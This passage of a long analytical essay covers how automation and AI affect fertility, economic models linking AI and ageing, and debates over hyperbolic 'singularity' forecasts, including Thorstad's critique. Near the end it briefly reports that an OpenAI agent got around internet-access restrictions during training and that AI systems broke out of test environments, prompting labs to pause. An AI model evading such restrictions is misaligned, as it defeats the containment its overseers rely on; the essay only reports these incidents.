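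Anelli and his co-authors attribute the shift to men's worse prospects at work. Robots reduced men's employment and earnings more than women's, which narrowed the income gap between them by 4.2%. Divorces rose by 9% and the number of unmarried couples living together by 10%. The fall in marriages was too small to distinguish from chance.

The most consistent finding is that total births do not change. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024) found no overall effect, and a summary by the labour research institute IZA, apparently of an earlier version with the same title, also reports none. The summary gives larger changes within groups, with births falling 15% among married women and rising 20% among unmarried women.

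These estimates are causal, assuming that robot adoption in Europe is unrelated to family trends in the United States. But they only compare areas, so they leave out anything that affects every area, such as cheaper goods or general worry about jobs. Twelve years is also too short to show how many children women will have over their lifetimes.

In Europe, the effect of robots on fertility seems to depend on the region. Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz (2023), in *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries*, applied a similar method to regions of six countries. Robots tended to lower fertility in heavily industrial and less educated regions, while fertility in prosperous, better educated regions may have risen.

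Robots mostly replaced men in factories. AI can do many office jobs held by women, so it could have the opposite effect on the relative earnings of men and women. The American results are therefore a weak basis for predicting how AI will affect births.

Ageing speeds up automation, but the robots it brings don't noticeably change the size of the next generation, so for robots, at least, the two effects don't form a feedback loop. A ten-point increase in ageing leads to about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, which is a smaller increase per thousand workers overall. In the United States, a larger increase in robots than this had no measurable effect on total births.

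### A model with one price for AI and ageing

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models AI, longer lives and the choice to have children together. They affect one another through the return to capital, which is what savers earn when firms use their money to buy machines or computers. Better AI raises this return by making firms want to invest more, while longer lives lower it by making people save more for retirement.

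Output in the model is

Y = K^0.33 · (H^0.5 + (φ · a)^0.5)^1.34

where K is ordinary capital, H is hours worked, a is AI capital and φ is the productivity of AI. Adults work and raise children in one period and, if they survive, retire in the next. Each child takes up about 19% of a parent's time. Yango raised AI productivity and then the chance of surviving to retirement, using shocks with a standard deviation of 1%, and recorded what followed.

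| Quantity | Better AI | Longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| Return to AI capital | +0.43% | −0.11% |
| Real interest rate | +0.08% | −0.2% |
| Output | +0.11% | +0.3% at its peak |
| Wage | +0.027% | +0.14% at its peak |
| Births | marginally higher | −0.2% |

The model's formula for the number of children, n, shows where the last row comes from:

n = (1 + d/w) / (κ · (2 + β · γ))

Here w is the wage, d is the household's dividend income, κ is the share of time each child takes, β is the weight people give to the future (0.96), and γ is the chance of surviving to retirement (0.93).

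In this model, wages would not affect births if families had no dividends. Higher pay lets parents afford more children but also increases the earnings they give up for each hour of childcare, and the two effects cancel exactly. With dividends, a higher wage on its own slightly reduces births. AI can therefore raise births only by raising dividends by a larger percentage than wages. Yango's explanation, that higher wages make families richer and so lead to more children, doesn't match this formula.

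The effect of longer lives is also small. Even if survival to retirement became certain, births would fall by only 2.3% before wages and dividends adjusted. World fertility has fallen by about half since the early 1950s, so this mechanism explains very little of the decline.

The model uses no outside data to estimate its effects. Its results depend on several assumptions:

- Yango set the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital at 2. Above about 3, better AI lowers wages and its positive effect on births disappears. One passage has the effect reversing and another has it fading towards zero. The estimates that Yango cites, from 0.4 to 1.3, are for capital in general and may not apply to AI that can do whole jobs.
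- The AI shock is about 1% and then fades. Yango also cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. A model of small, temporary disturbances can't show what growth on that scale would do.
- Yango set fertility at two children per household. In the model's equations each household then gives rise to two new ones, so the workforce doubles every generation. Replacement would be one. The United States, the country Yango uses as motivation, had 1.62 births per woman in 2023 and would have a workforce that shrinks without immigration.
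- Each period covers about half of adult life, but capital wears out by 8% per period, a typical rate for a single year. The timing of the effects can't be converted into calendar years.

The most reliable result is that AI and longer lives push the return to capital in opposite directions. Yango proves this for a wide range of assumptions about what families want. The birth figures are only illustrative. The paper's discussion describes the two forces as changing fertility in the same direction, but in the model's results they change it in opposite directions.

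### Why population and AI can often be separated

In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), Herbert Simon and Albert Ando worked out when a modeller can study the parts of a connected system separately. Their example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room soon even out, while the rooms take far longer to reach a common temperature. For the first few hours, each room can be studied as if the others didn't exist. Over several days, the modeller can ignore the cubicles and use a single temperature for each room.

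They called such a system nearly decomposable and wrote it as

x(t + 1) = (P + ε · C) · x(t)

where x is the list of all the variables, P contains the strong links within each group, C contains the links between groups, and ε is a small number. Over a short period, setting ε to zero changes the result very little. The error builds up, and after a time of roughly 1/ε the links between groups can dominate.

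World population grows far more slowly than the compute used to train the largest AI models. About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die, so population grows by about 0.85% a year, or less than 9% in a decade. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute behind the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, compute would grow nearly ten-million-fold in a decade. It would grow by about 0.9% every two days, roughly as much as population grows in a year.

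A forecast of AI over the next few years can therefore treat population as constant, even if population has a strong effect on technology. In the earlier example, where the research workforce shrinks by 1% a year, technology is 8.7% higher after ten years, compared with 9.1% if the workforce stays constant. This 0.4-percentage-point error is much smaller than the error that could come from uncertainty about β.

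Demographers have a different reason for leaving AI out of population forecasts, which is that automation has only a weak effect on births in the American robot data. The difference in speed doesn't justify leaving AI out, because here the fast variable, AI, would be affecting the slow one, population. The demographers' reason holds for now, but it is much less secure than the arithmetic about researchers because it depends on AI affecting families as little as robots have.

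Simon and Ando's theory also allows a model to replace a group of variables with a single average once they have settled. In the building example, a model of whole rooms can use one average temperature for each group of cubicles, because the temperatures within the group have evened out. A long-run population model can't treat AI this way, because AI capability hasn't settled at a stable level.

### Where the approximation fails

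The error from treating the number of researchers as constant grows with time, reaching about 6 points after fifty years in the same example. Changes in the birth rate take about twenty years to reach the workforce, so modellers can also ignore them in a forecast for 2035, but not in one for 2080.

In some countries, even ten years is too long to model ageing and automation separately. At the fertility that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect in East Asia, the workforce would eventually shrink by 2.5% a year, or 22% in a decade. If labour accounts for two-thirds of output and nothing else changes, output would fall by about 16% over that decade. Forecasts of South Korea's economy also have to allow for how firms respond to the shortage of workers. The country already had 19.7 robots per thousand industrial workers in 2014, compared with 8.4 in the United States.

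The age mix also changes faster than the total population. In the average OECD country, the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55 rises from 0.45 in 1990 to about 0.76 in 2025, or about 16% a decade. A model that holds only total population constant can therefore miss the demographic change that drives automation.

AI could also change death or birth rates directly, but population growth would still be slow for years. If nobody died from now on and births stayed at 130 million a year, the world would have 9.5 billion people after ten years, only 16% more than today. After fifty years it would have 14.7 billion, compared with the roughly 10 billion the United Nations projects. Better medicine could therefore make a forecast for 2075 badly wrong while hardly affecting one for 2035. A catastrophe could make even the 2035 forecast badly wrong, because population can fall much faster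 than it can grow.

The approximation can also fail because growth in AI slows. If spending on AI computing kept growing by 140% a year for a decade, it would rise more than 6,000-fold. Even if it started at $100 billion, it would reach several times the world's current annual output. Unless output also grows extremely fast, spending growth will have to slow towards the growth rate of the economy. The size of the workforce, its savings and the return to capital would then again affect how much computing power firms can afford.

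## The claim that everything converges on a singularity, and its critics

Several writers claim that population growth, the major turning points in history and the rise of AI are phases of one accelerating process that reaches its limit around the present. Over a decade or two, however, a modeller can usually treat population and AI separately.

### Turning points on a hyperbola

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a technical director at Google, popularised the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to his "law of accelerating returns", each advance supplies tools that speed up the next. His chart of milestones runs from the formation of our galaxy to the sequencing of human DNA, and the gaps between them shrink from billions of years to a few years. Kurzweil expects human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity, by which he means a break in human history, in 2045.

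Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reanalysed one version of the chart. He divided one year by each gap, which gives a rate of milestones per year, and fitted

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

The fit has an R² of 0.999. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but an exponential curve fitted to the same points has an R² of only 0.28. Because the formula's numerator is 2, the gap to the next milestone is about half the time left before 2029. The gap is about 1,000 years when 2,000 years remain, and about 100 years when 200 remain.

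Korotayev applied the same method to a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, which begins with the origin of life, and got 1.886 / (2027 − t), which puts the singularity in 2027. Panov himself had calculated a date of 2004, according to Korotayev's 2017 slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*. Korotayev takes the agreement between his two dates and the date from the 1960 population curve as evidence of a single regularity in the growth of complexity on Earth.

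He reads the date as an inflection point after which the pace of change will slow over the long term, not as a point where it becomes infinite. Panov has written about "post-singular" civilisations, so he too expects history to go on.

Taken literally, the formulas imply that in October 2026 milestones meant to be comparable to the industrial revolution are occurring almost once a year on Kurzweil's list and about eight times a year on Panov's. Either the slowdown that Korotayev expects has already begun or the formulas never described anything real, and the current pace of change is not enough to determine which.

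#### Who chose the milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the list that Korotayev took from Kurzweil. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reproduces its 27 entries. Four fall between 10 billion and 1 billion years ago. The next seven tenfold steps towards the present contain three, three, two, four, three, three and three entries, and the last hundred years contain two.

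A list with three entries for each tenfold drop in the time left before the singularity would give a rate of 1.87 divided by that time, almost the same as Panov's 1.886. So the law may only reflect that its compilers named about three turning points for each order of magnitude. People who summarise the past tend to do this, because they know recent events in more detail. A scholar in 1500 with the same habit would probably have found a singularity soon after 1500. The entries also differ in kind. One combines the invention of zero with the fall of Rome, and another combines sexual reproduction, photosynthesis and plate tectonics.

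Korotayev's partial answer, in his 2018 article *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, is that Panov in Moscow and Modis in Geneva compiled their lists of milestones from entirely different sources, without knowing of each other's work. This rules out copying, but not a shared way of looking at the past. Both lists date from around 2000, and both fitted singularity dates fall within thirty years of that. A real test would need a rule for what counts as a milestone, set before anyone looked at the dates.

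#### Why the two hyperbolas differ

Bellina and his co-authors object that writers such as Korotayev "mistakenly equate" the milestone curve with the population curve. In their model, any number of existing elements can combine to produce a milestone, although larger combinations succeed less often. Each new milestone multiplies the rate of further milestones by a fixed factor, which they estimate at 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's. The rate therefore follows a hyperbola, while the number of milestones grows only logarithmically.

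In the population model, only pairs can combine, so the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the population, and the population itself follows a hyperbola. When the time left before the singularity falls from 100 years to 10, the population grows tenfold, but the list of milestones gains only about three entries.

The distinction is correct, but it doesn't fully separate the two curves. In Kremer's theory, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, so hyperbolic population growth would produce hyperbolic growth in the rate of invention. That could connect the curves for the human period, but not for the billions of years before it. The pair model also explains births poorly. A larger pool of potential partners doesn't lead people to have more children, and the number of couples grows in proportion to population, not to its square.

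Bellina and colleagues, like Roodman, point out that growth in steps never becomes infinite. But this doesn't make the forecast much more believable. Suppose we apply the pair equation once every 25 years, starting from 2.8 billion people in 1960 and using the constant that would make the continuous curve infinite in 2026. The population reaches 25 billion in 2060 and more than 100 billion in 2085.

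### Moving the law to a new quantity

When population stopped following the hyperbola in the 1960s, supporters of the single law could argue that growth had continued in another form. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, suggests that the growth "simply shifted" from the number of people to human potential, meaning health, education, wealth and the ability to innovate. He argues that once life became safer, parents did better to invest in a few long-lived children than to have many, and that technology and human potential then improved each other. He puts the singularity around 2040, give or take a decade or two, and interprets it as the emergence of a "global brain" made of people and computers.

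Part of his evidence is that the speed of sending information rose 100-billion-fold in two centuries, from 0.03 bits per second by horse to billions by optical cable. But the first figure assumes that a courier carried a single letter on a month's journey. A courier with a thousand letters would have sent information a thousand times as fast.

Heylighen admits that human potential is hard to quantify, but he proposes measuring its growth through productivity. If productivity had followed a simple hyperbola towards 2040 since population left its hyperbolic curve, its growth rate would have risen from 1.3% a year in 1962 to nearly 4% in 2014. In Nordhaus's US figures, productivity growth had slowed to 1.0% by 2000–2014. On the measure Heylighen chose, then, hyperbolic growth did not shift from population to human potential. He also considers the date much less reliable than the transition itself.

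#### Population as a template for AI

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, treat the human population as "Real Intelligence" and its history as a model for the growth of AI. They assembled 206 population figures since 10,000 BCE and calculated the growth rate at each date. From about 1680 to 1966 the figures follow the 1960 hyperbola. Since then, population has grown roughly as

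N ∝ (t − 1919)^1.1

which is only slightly faster than a straight line. They conclude that "generic system constraints" prevented the infinity and will do the same for AI.

The analysis contains no AI data, so its conclusion about AI rests on an analogy with population growth. The analogy is weak because population growth slowed when people had fewer children, and nothing similar limits the production of chips. AI may well run into limits, but they would be different, such as money and electricity, and would apply at a different time.

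The template also gives a doubtful population forecast. Continued to 2100, the formula predicts about 15 billion people, nearly 50% more than the United Nations expects. Drozd-Rzoska and her co-authors connect the hidden date of 1919 with the end of the First World War and the invention of the feedback circuit. For 2026 they suggest the possible end of two current wars, but coincidences as good as these could be found for almost any year.

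#### What would count against it

The dates and quantities now include the following:

| Source of the date | What grows | Date | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | number of people | 2026 | infinity, if growth continues |
| Panov's own calculation | rate of milestones | 2004 | a "post-singular" phase |
| Korotayev, from Panov's list | rate of milestones | 2027 | gradual slowdown |
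| Korotayev, from Kurzweil's list | rate of milestones | 2029 | gradual slowdown |
| Heylighen | human potential and technology | about 2040 | a global brain |
| Kurzweil | technological change | 2045 | a break in human history |
| Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues | people, with AI by analogy | 2026 | none, because growth has already slowed |

Proponents of a singularity can say that growth has moved to human potential if population departs from the curve, that it has moved to AI if productivity disappoints, and that the predicted date was an inflection point if no explosive growth occurs then. Each explanation is possible, and growth can pass from one quantity to another. But a theory that allows all of these explanations after the event makes no prediction. To make it testable, its proponents would have to specify the next quantity and the growth rate it should reach before the data come in.

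### S-shaped curves

The early part of a hyperbola or exponential looks much like the lower half of a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which speeds up to a midpoint and then levels off. Modis fitted a logistic curve to 28 milestones and used it to estimate when later ones would come. He therefore rejects the singularity that Kurzweil inferred from a list Modis had compiled.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, modelled AI development as a sum of logistic waves, each of which grows fastest at its midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. They counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and found three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The third has a ceiling of about 1,665 systems, compared with 63 for the second. They expect the third wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. A separate count of research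 papers also gave a midpoint around 2024.

The data stop before the midpoint of the third wave, so its upper half is much less certain than these figures suggest. Jin and his co-authors also fitted separate curves to the systems built by universities, by companies and by the two jointly. Those curves have midpoints in 2018, 2023 and 2022, all earlier than the midpoint for the total, and their ceilings add up to about 500 fewer systems than the total's ceiling. Unless many systems came from elsewhere, the fits contradict one another.

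The years since 2023 allow a partial check. The curve fitted to all systems puts the rate of new systems in October 2026 only 7% below its peak, a drop too small to notice. The curve fitted to papers on language is easier to test, because it implies that the rate of new papers peaked in 2022 and has since fallen by about 60%. That is hard to believe, since language models took over the field in those years.

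Measured capability didn't slow down after 2024 either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on the model *GPT-6 Astra* give scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score rose by about 16 points in the 21 months up to December 2024 and by about 25 in the next 21. This contradicts the claim that AI developed fastest around 2024, at least if development means what systems can do and not how many there are. The wave could still fade in the 2030s.

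Logistic waves don't rule out a singularity. Heylighen describes a model by Richard Coren in which each S-curve is shorter and steeper than the last, so that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Whether a sequence of waves levels off or accelerates towards a singularity depends on how quickly new waves start and how large they are, and three past waves of AI are too few to establish either. Because Jin's model makes an exception for breakthroughs, it can, like the single law, be made to fit almost any outcome by adding another curve.

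### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) examines the narrower claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that such growth would last long enough to produce that gap. He uses the forecast of an infinite population by 2026 to illustrate how rapid growth can end.

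Hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude is rare, so Thorstad gives it a low probability until its defenders produce strong evidence. This is a fair demand on anyone who claims to know that an explosion will happen, but it has less force against someone who thinks there is, say, a 20% chance. Its force also depends on what one compares AI with. World economic growth sped up greatly over ten thousand years, though historians disagree about whether it did so smoothly. By 2026 there was also direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research, though not yet by enough for a self-sustaining feedback loop.

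**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that the problems themselves get harder, so AI researchers would face the same difficulty. He is right about that, but harder ideas stop an acceleration only if λ/β is below 1, and estimates for AI software fall both above and below 1.

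His main example, computer chips, actually points the other way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote the speed of improvement as

rate of change in intelligence = design effort / recalcitrance

where recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He based this on the steady doubling of chip capacity, which he imagined taking place with constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so recalcitrance must have risen.

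But the 18-fold increase is in effort per doubling, while Bostrom's formula uses effort per unit of improvement. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about 3-million-fold over the period. The absolute gain each year was therefore about 3 million times as large at the end as at the start, for 18 times the effort, so recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell by a factor of about 165,000. With Thorstad's correction, Bostrom's equation still gives a singularity, with a scale effect of 0.8 instead of 1. The remaining objection is that intelligence may not grow in step with chips.

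Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck is enough to halt an explosion. His example supports a weaker conclusion, since speeding up nine-tenths of a process can still make the whole process up to ten times as fast. The bottleneck argument looks like the critics' strongest in late 2026, because Claude still led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August. It will weaken if that share keeps rising.

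Chips are getting harder to improve because transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, smaller ones overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. So far, AI companies have got around this by buying more chips. Their spending cannot outgrow the economy for ever, so Thorstad is right that growth must slow eventually. But this doesn't mean it will slow before AI far exceeds human intelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that physics allows much more intelligence per unit of energy than today's chips provide.

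Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Transistors per chip rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. He challenges his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and says that nobody has.

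METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete now grows exponentially, doubling about every 131 days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and the best systems have reached that level, so the recent trend is uncertain. The choice of scale also matters more than Thorstad allows. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Intelligence has no natural unit, which is a problem both for those who claim that it grows hyperbolically and for those who claim that it doesn't.

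Thorstad's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers has held up better. Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately better systems, and pointed to the gap between Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and an average person. Thorstad answers that Turing is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

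His conclusion that nobody has shown an explosion to be likely still seems right. His stronger view, that the hypothesis is clearly false, looks less secure than it did in 2024 because two of his five reasons depend on measurements that have since changed or that point the other way.

### Whether a law leaves room for decisions

If one equation covers the origin of sex, the fall of Rome and the internet, human choices can hardly affect the trend it describes. In 2026, two leading companies deliberately held back some of their work, which provides a small test of that idea.

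OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused AI training in response to risks they saw. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks in August and held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models.

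In a hyperbolic model, a pause delays the singularity only by the length of the pause, because the growth rate depends on the level reached and not on the date. If the singularity is ten years away and growth stops for one year, it is still ten years away when growth resumes. In practice the delay could be shorter, since chips and ideas accumulate during the pause and competitors keep working. Anthropic seems to have had competitors in mind in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its rivals.

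Lasting changes have a much larger effect than pauses. Halving the growth rate at every level, for example by permanently halving the effort, would double the remaining time from ten years to twenty. Changing how growth responds to size could remove the singularity altogether. This happened with population when hundreds of millions of couples had fewer children and the 1960 equation stopped applying.

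The couples may also have been following a law, since Galor and Weil's model makes their choices endogenous. The same may be true of the pauses, which came after AI systems had become capable enough to break out of their test environments. But a law that covered the pauses would need an equation for how people respond to danger, and neither the milestone curves nor the models of self-improving AI contain one.

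OpenAI has said it will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. If safeguards become harder to build as AI systems grow more capable, a company that kept to this rule would have to pause for longer each time. This would slow its progress as well as delay it, provided that its competitors did the same.
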